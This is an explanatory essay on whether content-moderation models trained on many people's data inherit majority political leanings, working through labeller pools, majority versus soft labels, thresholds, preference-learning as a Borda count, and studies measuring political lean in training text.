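# Does a moderation model trained on many people's data inherit the majority's political leanings?

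## The two arguments and how a moderation model is made

A moderation model is a program that judges whether a post on an online platform breaks a rule. The platform then removes the post, hides it or sends it to a person for review. These models learn from text that very many people wrote and from paid workers' verdicts on example posts. One argument is that a model made this way must reflect the majority's views. A rival argument is that the people who pick the text, hire the workers and write the rules matter more, because their choices determine which views look neutral.

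In July 2026, the digital-rights group EFF called automated moderation "the new norm". It traced the growth from 2017, when Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent", to 2020, when the pandemic suddenly left platforms with far fewer human moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users post in a quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. By June 2026 language models had taken over half of the review requests that once went to people at Meta, and the company was aiming for 90% on some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta says the new models make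 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Some employees warn that mistaken removals could have political consequences, while Meta denies political bias, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

### Two kinds of moderation model

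The older kind is the trained classifier, a model that scores each post on how likely it is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Developers gather thousands of example posts, pay people to mark each one as breaking the rule or not, and adjust the classifier until its scores match the marks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is never given the policy, meaning the written rules on what counts as a violation. It infers the rule from what the posts marked as violations have in common. If the people marking the examples read a rule more strictly for one group than for another, the classifier learns the stricter reading and has no written policy to check it against.

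The newer kind is a language model that takes a policy and a post as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. A platform can change a rule by editing the policy's text, whereas a classifier would need new examples and retraining. The platform also doesn't have to write its own rules, because OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) came with a set of ready-made policies that developers can give directly to the model.

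Human judgments still shape a model of this kind. OpenAI trained the in-house forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it whenever it matched experts' judgments on how a policy applied. Even with a written rule, the model may not apply it as the rule's writers would. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to match the company's reference verdicts under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts and the in-house model for 52.2%.

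OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the policy-reading model, which is slow and expensive to run on everything. In areas such as self-harm, the company therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out content that touches on the subject, and the slower model then judges that content. The slower model can correct the classifier when it flags too much, but it cannot catch violations that the classifier missed, because it never receives them.

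### Six points at which human views enter

Take an invented post from an argument over immigration: "They come here to live off the rest of us. Send them all back."

A language model learns from a large body of writing, called its training text or pretraining data, before anyone gives it rules. It learns which words tend to appear together, such as whether "send them back" usually appears among slurs or in ordinary political argument. The writers' views influence the model at this stage, as do the preferences of whoever decided which writing to collect.

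The platform's staff must then set the policy, deciding whether immigrants count as a protected group and whether the rules exempt arguments about immigration law. One policy could treat the post as an attack on a group, while another could allow its second sentence as a crude opinion about deportation. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's own experts still make these decisions, and they also design, train and evaluate the AI systems.

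Next, labellers (also called annotators or raters) mark example posts as breaking the rule or not. Suppose ten labellers judge this post. Six mark it as hate speech, and four see it as a harsh remark about border policy. The labeller pool is all the people whose labels are used to train the model, weighted by how many labels each gave. A person who labels 5,000 posts counts a hundred times as much as one who labels 50.

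Someone must then decide how to record a six-to-four split. The usual choice is the majority label, the verdict most labellers gave, which records the post as a violation and omits the four dissenting verdicts. The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of labellers who marked the post as a violation, here 0.6.

Language models usually then go through preference training, in which they learn from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If the raters tend to prefer answers that treat talk of deportation as hateful, a moderation model built on the result may also treat it as hateful. An operator can try to counter this with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, but the operator then decides what kind of person that is.

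The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the platform acts. If a classifier gives the post 0.7, the platform takes it down at a threshold of 0.6 and leaves it up at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more violations, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of rule-abiding posts that the model wrongly flags. Although a threshold is politically neutral in itself, it can have political effects if one side's ordinary way of talking tends to score higher than the other's. Platforms that use policy-reading models also choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells operators to bring their own categories, definitions and thresholds.

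### The majority argument

Put as strongly as possible, the argument that the majority must prevail has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting its data, and where the data conflict, the best single prediction is the most common answer.
2. The data come from so many people that individual quirks cancel out and leave what most contributors share.
3. On contested political matters, what most contributors share favours one side.
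4. Words in a policy such as "hateful" or "degrading" need interpreting, and a model can interpret them only through patterns it took from the same data.
5. Moderation decisions will therefore favour the majority's side, however carefully the platform writes its rules.

The premise about interpretation extends the argument to models that read a policy. If the premise were false, a platform could avoid the majority's political leanings by writing down what it wanted.

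Meta came close to this position in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 language models. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and blamed "the types of training data available on the internet". The statement is about chatbots, and Meta offered no measurements of the training text to support it. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) saw the campaign against bias more as an effort to please the American right than as a search for neutrality.

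Meta's own results count against the claim that the web determines a model's politics. Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean at half the rate of its predecessor, Llama 3.3. The internet is unlikely to have changed that much between the two releases, so something Meta did probably caused the drop. Meta does not explain which change was responsible. It had also more than doubled the amount of training text since Llama 3, so the cause could be the text or the later training.

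Four years earlier, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had also traced the views in language models to web text, but they were concerned about bias in the other direction. They argued that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are overrepresented in English-language training data relative to the population. In 2025, 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasted Meta's concern about left-wing bias with the research on discrimination by race, gender and nationality.

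Bender and colleagues give evidence mostly about who writes. OpenAI built the training text of GPT-2, an early language model, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. These figures are little evidence of the text's politics, because a young, male readership could tilt a collection of links left or right.

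Their explanation also fits the majority argument badly. When a view takes up more of the text than its share of the population, the number of people who hold it doesn't explain the excess. Bender and colleagues attribute the excess to a series of selections, some of them made by developers. To assemble text for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia, a set of books, or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Another widely known collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words are sexual, but the list includes terms that gay communities use about themselves, so pages where those communities used the terms were removed too.

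### The counter-argument

Critics of the majority argument can accept that models follow the most common answer in their data, but they dispute that large numbers make the data fair. Averaging cancels out quirks that point in all directions, but a skewed sample of a million people is still skewed, and someone chose who was in it. Even "the internet" is a selection. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta trains on public web data, licensed data and public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and another company would have a different mix.

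The best evidence for this side concerns labellers. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) describes them as an "implicit jury" in which the majority rules, and forum moderators seldom get to choose its members. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford built a system that lets them choose. It uses each labeller's past verdicts to predict how that person would judge a new comment, then assembles a jury with the makeup the moderator specifies. Eighteen moderators of forums on sites such as Reddit and Discord specified juries of twelve by gender, race and political viewpoint. Their juries had nearly three times the proportion of non-white members found in the whole pool, and they reached a different verdict 14% of the time.

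The jurors all came from the same pool, so the result suggests that the choice of jurors changed some verdicts. The effect seems limited, because 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The moderators set race, gender and politics together, so the figure cannot show how much the political mix alone mattered.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saw the main risk in a similar place. "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. These raters make the comparisons used in preference training. Altman said that selecting them was the part OpenAI understood least, and that the company had not yet built a way to verify that its sample was representative. He was describing a worry about chatbots and gave no measurements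 of bias. Still, it is telling that he worried most about a stage where the developer hires the people involved.

### Whose majority?

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "majority", which can refer to several groups. It can mean most people in a country, though a platform that operates worldwide has no single population to consult. It can mean most of the people who write online, where prolific writers are counted many times and people who only read are not counted. It can also mean most of the labellers, who may have little in common with the users they judge. EFF cites a 2025 finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology that labelled data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain errors and bias, partly because companies hired so few people who speak those languages.

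Finally, there is the majority opinion on a single post, which is the only one that a majority label records. This majority can be narrow, as Gordon and colleagues found in earlier work that up to a third of expert labellers disagree over an average comment.

An example with invented numbers shows how the make-up of a labelling pool can affect the labels. Suppose a country is evenly divided between two parties, but a pool of 100 labellers contains 60 supporters of party A and 40 of party B. If 70% of A's supporters and 30% of B's flag an insult aimed at A's voters, it gets 42 + 12 = 54 flags. If the rates are reversed for the same insult aimed at B's voters, it gets 18 + 28 = 46. Under majority labels, the first insult is a violation and the second is acceptable, even though neither party has a majority in the country and the counts differ by only eight flags. Soft labels, which record the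 share of labellers who flagged each insult, would be 0.54 and 0.46. With 50 labellers from each party, both insults would get 50 flags. The make-up of the pool would hardly matter for a death threat that 95% of each group would flag.

### Two meanings of lean

A model can lean politically in the opinions it expresses or by treating comparable posts unequally. Meta tested its Llama 4 chatbots for both. It measured the first by the rate of answers with a strong political slant. For the second, it counted unequal refusals, where a chatbot helps with a request from one side of a debate but refuses the equivalent request from the other, and reported a rate under 1% on a set of debated questions.

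The political opinions a model expresses and the way it treats political content need not go together. A classifier outputs only a score, not opinions, yet it can score an insult to one party's voters higher than the same insult to the other's. A chatbot that argues for higher taxes whenever anyone asks may still apply a rule against threats equally to both sides. Questionnaires make expressed opinions easy to measure, but a user whose post has disappeared has a complaint about treatment. For a moderation model, political lean therefore means a systematic difference in how it treats comparable content from or about different political sides. If it wrongly flags 4% of one side's rule-abiding posts and 2% of comparable posts from the other, it leans, even if the underlying language model answers every political question neutrally.

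## What a classifier learns when labellers disagree

When labellers disagree about a post, the best score an ordinary classifier can give it is the share who would flag it. If 60% would, that score is 0.6. The majority's view becomes the verdict only when developers round that share to a yes or no, either before training, by keeping only majority labels, or afterwards, by setting a threshold. The argument that the majority must prevail assumes that, where the data conflict, the best single prediction is the most common answer, which is not quite right for an ordinary classifier.

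### Why the score approaches a share

A classifier learns by adjusting its scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss. If the model gives a post the score p, the loss is −ln p when a labeller marked the post as a violation and −ln(1 − p) when the labeller found it acceptable. Confident mistakes therefore produce a larger loss. For a post that the labeller accepted, a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, while a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7.

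Now suppose that a share s of the labellers flag the post. The average loss is

L(p) = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

−s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = s.

With s = 0.6, the average loss is 0.673 at a score of 0.6, 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.984 at 0.9. A model that scored every post at 0.9, close to the majority's label, would therefore fit the labels worse than one that scored every post at 0.5.

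The same ten labels add up to the same loss whether they are all on one post or spread across ten posts that the model can't distinguish. The result does depend on the choice of loss, however. If the developer measured error as the absolute difference between label and score, the average would be s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. This is a straight line in p, and whenever more than half of the labellers flag the post, its lowest point is at p = 1, so training would produce the majority's verdict instead of the share.

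Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, was trained on the share of raters who found each comment toxic. Three to ten raters judged each training comment, and a comment that six of ten found toxic got the label 0.6, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a version trained on 38 million records with cross-entropy loss. The service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

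Given how Perspective scores are derived, a score of 0.7 can be taken to mean only that about seven in ten of the tool's own raters would find the comment toxic. Researchers sometimes extend this to people in general, as *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) does when it interprets 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Whether a forum's users would agree depends on how closely they resemble the raters.

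### Splitting the share into groups

The share is an average over everyone in the labeller pool, so it can be written as a sum over groups:

score = (weight of A × flagging rate of A) + (weight of B × flagging rate of B) + …

A group's weight is its fraction of all the labels, and its flagging rate is the fraction of its members who would flag the post.

In a hypothetical pool of labellers, supporters of party A give 60% of the labels, supporters of party B give 30%, and people who support neither give 10%. The platform removes posts that the classifier scores above 0.5.

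| Post | A flags | B flags | Neither flags | Score with 60/30/10 | Score with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult to B's voters | 30% | 80% | 50% | 0.47 (stays) | 0.53 (goes) |
| 2. The same insult to A's voters | 70% | 20% | 50% | 0.53 (goes) | 0.47 (stays) |
| 3. Death threat | 97% | 95% | 96% | 0.96 (goes) | 0.96 (goes) |

The insult to B's voters scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.47 and stays up, so the classifier favours the pool's largest group, as in the earlier two-party example. If the developer weights the three groups equally, the verdicts on both insults reverse, though the posts, the written rules and the training method are unchanged.

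Giving the three groups equal weight therefore makes the classifier lean the other way instead of making it neutral, because B's supporters in this example separate the two insults more sharply (80% against 20%) than A's supporters do (70% against 30%). The two insults get the same score only if the pool has three A supporters for every two B supporters. With 54% A supporters, 36% B supporters and 10% who support neither, for instance, both insults score exactly 0.5. A developer who wanted equal treatment would have to know the flagging rates before choosing the weights, and another pair of posts could need different weights.

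By the same formula, moving ten percentage points of weight from A to B changes a post's score by 0.1 times the difference between the two groups' flagging rates. This raises the score of the insult to B's voters from 0.47 to 0.52, enough to remove it, but changes the death threat's score by only 0.002. Someone who complains that a pool is lopsided therefore also has to show that the groups judge the posts at issue differently. Some groups do seem to judge posts differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

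A large group doesn't always get its way, either. Suppose 45% of A's supporters flag some other post, along with 80% of B's and half of the rest. The post scores 0.56 and is removed, even though A's supporters give 60% of the labels and most of them would have kept it. Their view loses because they are divided, while most of B's supporters agree. The classifier learns the majority view on each post, and different people make up that majority each time. Over thousands of posts, its verdicts need not match any party's programme or any single labeller's opinions.

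### What majority labels discard

A developer who keeps only majority labels rounds each share to 0 or 1 before training. If the whole pool voted on every post, the share for the insult to B's voters would go from 0.47 to 0, and the share for the insult to A's voters from 0.53 to 1. The classifier would then learn to treat near-ties as unanimous.

In practice only a few people judge each post, so the majority label depends partly on who happened to get it. The classifier's score approaches the chance that most of a post's labellers flag it. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the mathematics for a simplified model of labelling. With three labellers and a pool in which 60% would flag a post, that chance is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, close to the share who would flag it. With 101 labellers it is 0.98. For the insult to A's voters, which 53% would flag,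 the chance is 0.545 with three labellers and about 0.73 with 101. So a company that pays for more labels per post but keeps only the majority label pushes its classifier's scores on disputed posts closer to 0 or 1.

Majority labels are still a good choice when disagreement comes from mistakes. If each labeller independently mislabels 10% of posts, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% of them and a majority of five on 0.9%. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that voting also considerably reduced artificial errors in image labels when there were many labellers and error rates were low. Cheng and colleagues add that training on every label gives better results if the developer's assumptions about how labellers behave are right, but majority labels are more robust if those assumptions are wrong. In that case, adding labellers stops improving a model trained on every label but still slowly improves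 one trained on majority labels.

These arguments rely on the assumption that each item has a correct label. In the model that Cheng and colleagues use, all labellers apply the same standard and differ only in how noisily they apply it. Supporters of two parties may apply different standards, in which case combining their labels removes minority opinions along with mistakes. A verdict held by 30% of the pool wins a majority vote of three labellers drawn at random 22% of the time, and a vote of five only 16% of the time.

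One experiment suggests that much of the disagreement over hate speech comes from people applying different standards. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each marked as hateful, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also highlighted the words that led to their labels, which made it possible to compare how they had read the posts. On posts where they split between hateful and offensive, 58% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some exactly the same words. Careless reading doesn't explain that pattern well. However, the dataset doesn't record who the crowdworkers were, so it cannot show whether politics affected where they drew the line.

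Rounding can also make a whole dataset stricter than the people who labelled it. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments were sexist. Among the Moroccan comments, 21.2% got two "sexist" votes out of three, which a majority label rounds up, and 13.6% got one, which it rounds down. The majority labels therefore mark 49.2% of the Moroccan comments as sexist, while the average labeller flagged 46.7% and the most lenient flagged 33.2%. The difference from the average is small, but the majority labels don't record the most lenient labeller's dissents.

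### How far real models depart from the ideal

The derivation assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give every post its own score. Three labels on a post can only yield a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is far too coarse to tell 0.47 from 0.53. Reducing the typical sampling error to 0.03 would take about 280 labels on a single post. A real classifier compensates by using the labels on similar posts, which works only as well as it can identify which posts are similar.

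Suppose that 200 training posts contain "send them back". In 150 of them the phrase appears among slurs, and 90% of labellers flag those posts. The other 50 are arguments about deportation law, and 20% flag them. If the model relies on the phrase and can't tell the two uses apart, its best score for all 200 posts is the average, 0.725. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.5 would then remove the legal arguments, even though most labellers (80%) didn't flag them. If one political side uses the phrase in ordinary argument more than the other does, the mistake also gives the model a political lean that no group of labellers holds.

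Borrowing also has a milder effect, which Bazaid and Zubiaga observed in Arabic language models that they trained only on majority labels. The models flagged 12 to 14% of the comments that none of the three labellers had found sexist and 78 to 80% of those that all three had, with a gradual rise in between, even though the training data did not include the vote counts. The models probably averaged over similar comments that had received opposite majority labels. This partly undoes the rounding, so majority labels do less damage in practice than the calculation for a whole pool suggests.

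Soft labels work less well in practice than in theory. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on them, the scores moved closer to the actual split among labellers on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further from it on unanimous comments in six of the eight. The scores had moved away from 0 and 1 on all sorts of comments, including many that nobody disputed. The researchers also measured how well the scores identified disputed comments, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.672, and a simple model based on word counts reached 0.600. Wording gives only weak clues about which comments people will disagree on, at least to models of this kind.

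Muhumuza and colleagues found a similar result with HateXplain. Their models classified about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones correctly, whether they were trained on majority labels or soft labels. Soft labels did lower the model's average confidence in its wrong answers about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, from 0.71 to 0.65. A third model, which kept each labeller's labels separate, was even less confident but also less accurate on disputed posts. The researchers conclude that the problem must be fixed earlier, in how people are asked to label.

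Part of the accuracy gap may come from the test itself, which counts the majority label as the right answer. If 60% of a large pool would call a post hateful and the rest would not, the majority of three randomly chosen labellers will match the pool's majority only 65% of the time. A model that always predicted the pool's majority view would then be marked wrong on 35% of such posts. This explanation is weaker for the Arabic comments, where the same three people labelled everything in their dialect. The majority-label models and the language model GPT-5.6 Terra still erred on 30 to 45% of the disputed Arabic comments, compared with 9 to 23% of the unanimous ones.

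### What the threshold does to disputed posts

Raising the threshold leaves many disputed posts up. At 0.8, the two insults in the table, which score 0.47 and 0.53, both stay up, and the death threat, which scores 0.96, still comes down. Changing the pool from 60/30/10 to equal thirds no longer alters any of the three verdicts. Coral Project's software for news sites rejects comments with a Perspective score above 0.8 by default, according to its *talk plugin toxic comments*, and *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9 for research with Perspective.

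A threshold of 0.8 in effect requires four-fifths of the pool to agree before a post comes down. Any group with more than 20% of the labels can keep a post up by not flagging it. In the example, B's supporters have 30% of the labels, and only a fifth of them flag the insult to A's voters. Even if everybody else flagged it, the score would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the insult would stay. With a threshold of 0.25, B's supporters could get a post removed on their own.

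Small groups gain nothing from the higher threshold. If a group gives 5% of the labels and only its members recognise a coded slur against them, the slur scores 0.05 and stays up whether the threshold is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1. The higher threshold can even make such a group worse off, because insults that most but not all outsiders recognise will now stay up too. High thresholds reduce disputes between large political camps, but they give less protection to people who need others to notice an attack on them.

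How well a high threshold protects disputed posts also depends on how the developer recorded the labels. With soft labels, the insult to A's voters scores 0.53 and stays up at a threshold of 0.8. If the whole pool votes and the developer keeps only the majority label, the same insult scores 1 and comes down. A platform that combines majority labels with a high threshold may therefore leave up far fewer disputed posts than it expects. At a threshold of 0.5, the choice of labels makes no difference to an ideal classifier, because rounding a share to 0 or 1 leaves it on the same side of the threshold.

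### Why learning from comparisons isn't majority rule

In preference training, the developer first uses the raters' comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that raters prefer answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

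and cross-entropy loss again measures the fit.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons from raters with different views ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted rate of winning equals its average actual rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score. Much like the derivation for classifiers, the proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score.

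Under the Borda count, an answer can lose even when a majority ranks it first. Suppose there are three possible answers about a disputed post: leave it up (X), leave it up with a warning (Y), or remove it (Z). Of 100 raters, 60 rank them X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40 in pairwise votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for last. X gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, Y gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and Z gets 40. The warning wins because nobody ranks it last, although most raters would rather leave the post up without one.

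The Borda count and majority rule can differ only when there are three or more answers, so whoever supplies the answers can influence the result. If the developer never offers removal as an option, X beats Y by 60 to 40 and the post stays up without a warning, though no rater has changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an answer can also change the winner. The choice of which pairs to show raters matters too. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which leaving out one comparison determines the outcome.

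Developers can restore majority rule here too by rounding the votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win, and X comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training respects pairwise majorities if a single person judges each pair, though the recorded "majority" on a pair is then just that person's choice. The choice of loss matters again, and *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs losses that correspond to different voting rules.

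Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain a little convenience, but poorer students lose information they badly need. Numerical ratings of how useful each answer was could have captured that difference. The researchers prove that comparisons between answers cannot capture it in general, however many the developer collects.

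They also tested what happens when raters follow different instructions. In a public set of comparisons, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, although neither group of raters had been asked to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

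Under a Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their views. In the disputed post example, the 60 raters who want no warning could pretend to prefer removal to a warning, ranking the answers X, Z, Y. The totals would then be 120 for X, 100 for Z and 80 for Y, and the post would stay up without a warning. This would require coordination among raters who each see only a few pairs, but a committed political group in the pool could in principle get more than its share of influence this way.

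## The politics of the training text and its effect on decisions

About one in twenty documents in language models' training text takes a political side, and roughly twice as many lean left as lean right. This fits the majority argument's premise that the data favour one side, but the effect on moderation seems small. In the best controlled experiment, changing the politics of the training text barely altered a hate-speech classifier's overall accuracy, and in most cases shifted its accuracy on hate against particular groups by one or two percentage points.

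### What the text contains

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of language models whose developers have published their training text: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The training texts don't overlap, so a lean that appears in all three can't come from one shared dataset. The researchers drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from the largest dataset and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. They used two other language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the researchers used that label, and if the two gave opposite leans, they used Gemma's.

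| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later training on more filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, main training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, main training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, chatbot training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
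| Pairs of answers | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The remaining documents count as neutral. Most have nothing to do with politics, such as programming exercises and cancer studies, but the category also includes balanced and centrist political writing.

The lean in the table is strongest in the example answers that developers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Some of the political material there has keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect" alongside "request" and "assistant", so it probably consists of example answers to offensive requests. The instructions for sorting the documents listed support for social justice as a left-leaning position, so an answer that declines to repeat a racial stereotype could count as left-leaning. In any case, developers choose these examples one dataset at a time and have far more control over them than over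 the web, so this lean reflects developers' choices more than what most people write.

Ceron and colleagues tested the two-model classifier behind these ratios on 2,923 human-labelled American news articles. It identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83% of the time and its right-leaning labels 80%. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles, the true leftward lean could be stronger than the table shows. If the same error rates held for web text, Dolma 3's ratio would rise from 1.77 to about 2.3.

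They may not hold, however, because nearly all web text is neutral. The researchers' second test used 145 web documents that all leaned left or right, so it didn't measure how often the classifier finds a lean in neutral pages. In the news test, it labelled 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. It must make fewer such errors on programming exercises, since it found a lean in only 6% of Dolma 3. But if it wrongly flagged just 1% of the neutral pages in Dolma 3, about one in six of the documents it labelled political would be neutral. These errors could easily favour one side. The instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as right-leaning, but "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name in the United States, so the classifier might label a page of plain tax advice left-leaning.

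As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from 94 popular American news sites. Left-leaning sites supplied 80 to 86% of these pages in the three datasets that record web addresses. The researchers describe this estimate as independent of the classifier, but they counted only pages that the classifier had already marked as left or right. Also, 74 of the 94 sites (79%) count as left-leaning, so the result would be similar if every site supplied the same number of pages. The training text probably does lean left, since the lean appears in every dataset and the known errors would mostly hide left-leaning text, but the exact size of the lean is much less certain.

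### From the text to a model's answers

A lean in the text matters only if models pick it up. To test this, Ceron and colleagues compared positions on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the researchers turned the counts into a score:

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The score runs from −1, where every document with a position opposes the policy, to 1, where every one supports it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. On restricting immigration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, which gives −0.09. The Pile was also split almost evenly on immigration. An overall left-to-right ratio of two to one would therefore be a poor guide to what the text contains on immigration, the subject of the invented post that ends "Send them all back".

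The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They used six wordings of each statement and twelve sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The models' positions closely followed those in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of eight scores rise and fall in perfect proportion. The correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the versions of OLMo 3. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

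A correlation over eight issues is imprecise. Falcon's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Even with more issues, the correlation wouldn't show whether a model learned its positions from its particular training text or from something that all these datasets and models have in common. The positions in the four main training datasets are so similar that they correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's training text almost as well as Falcon's own.

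A model can also be more one-sided than its training text even when the two are highly correlated. Suppose the text scores 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 on three issues and the model scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. The correlation is 1, although the model has turned mild leanings into firm positions. This matters because the majority argument depends on whether a model reproduces a 60–40 split or always gives the majority's view.

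Using language models as judges adds another doubt. If GPT-5.4 mini shares the tested models' leanings, it may label ambiguous documents as having those leanings, which would make the match look closer than it is. Human labels reduce this risk but don't remove it. GPT-5.4 mini's "support" and "oppose" verdicts had an average precision of 78% when checked against those labels, and the two human labellers agreed only moderately with each other on some issues. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations are "associative rather than causal".

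*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that text can change a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an older Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese text, and trained it further on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates had a weaker effect, so the slant of the articles mattered as well as their subject. A few thousand articles would probably have less effect on a model already trained on a lot of Chinese text.

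The balance of left- and right-leaning documents in a dataset doesn't always predict the political views a model will learn from it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a model that was trained further on right-leaning economic material and then tested for extreme views. Its hard-right score rose from 0.09 to 0.28, but its hard-left score also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. Training on data about musical taste had a larger effect, raising one model's hard-right score to 0.65. However, both experiments measured what the models wrote, not how they moderated content.

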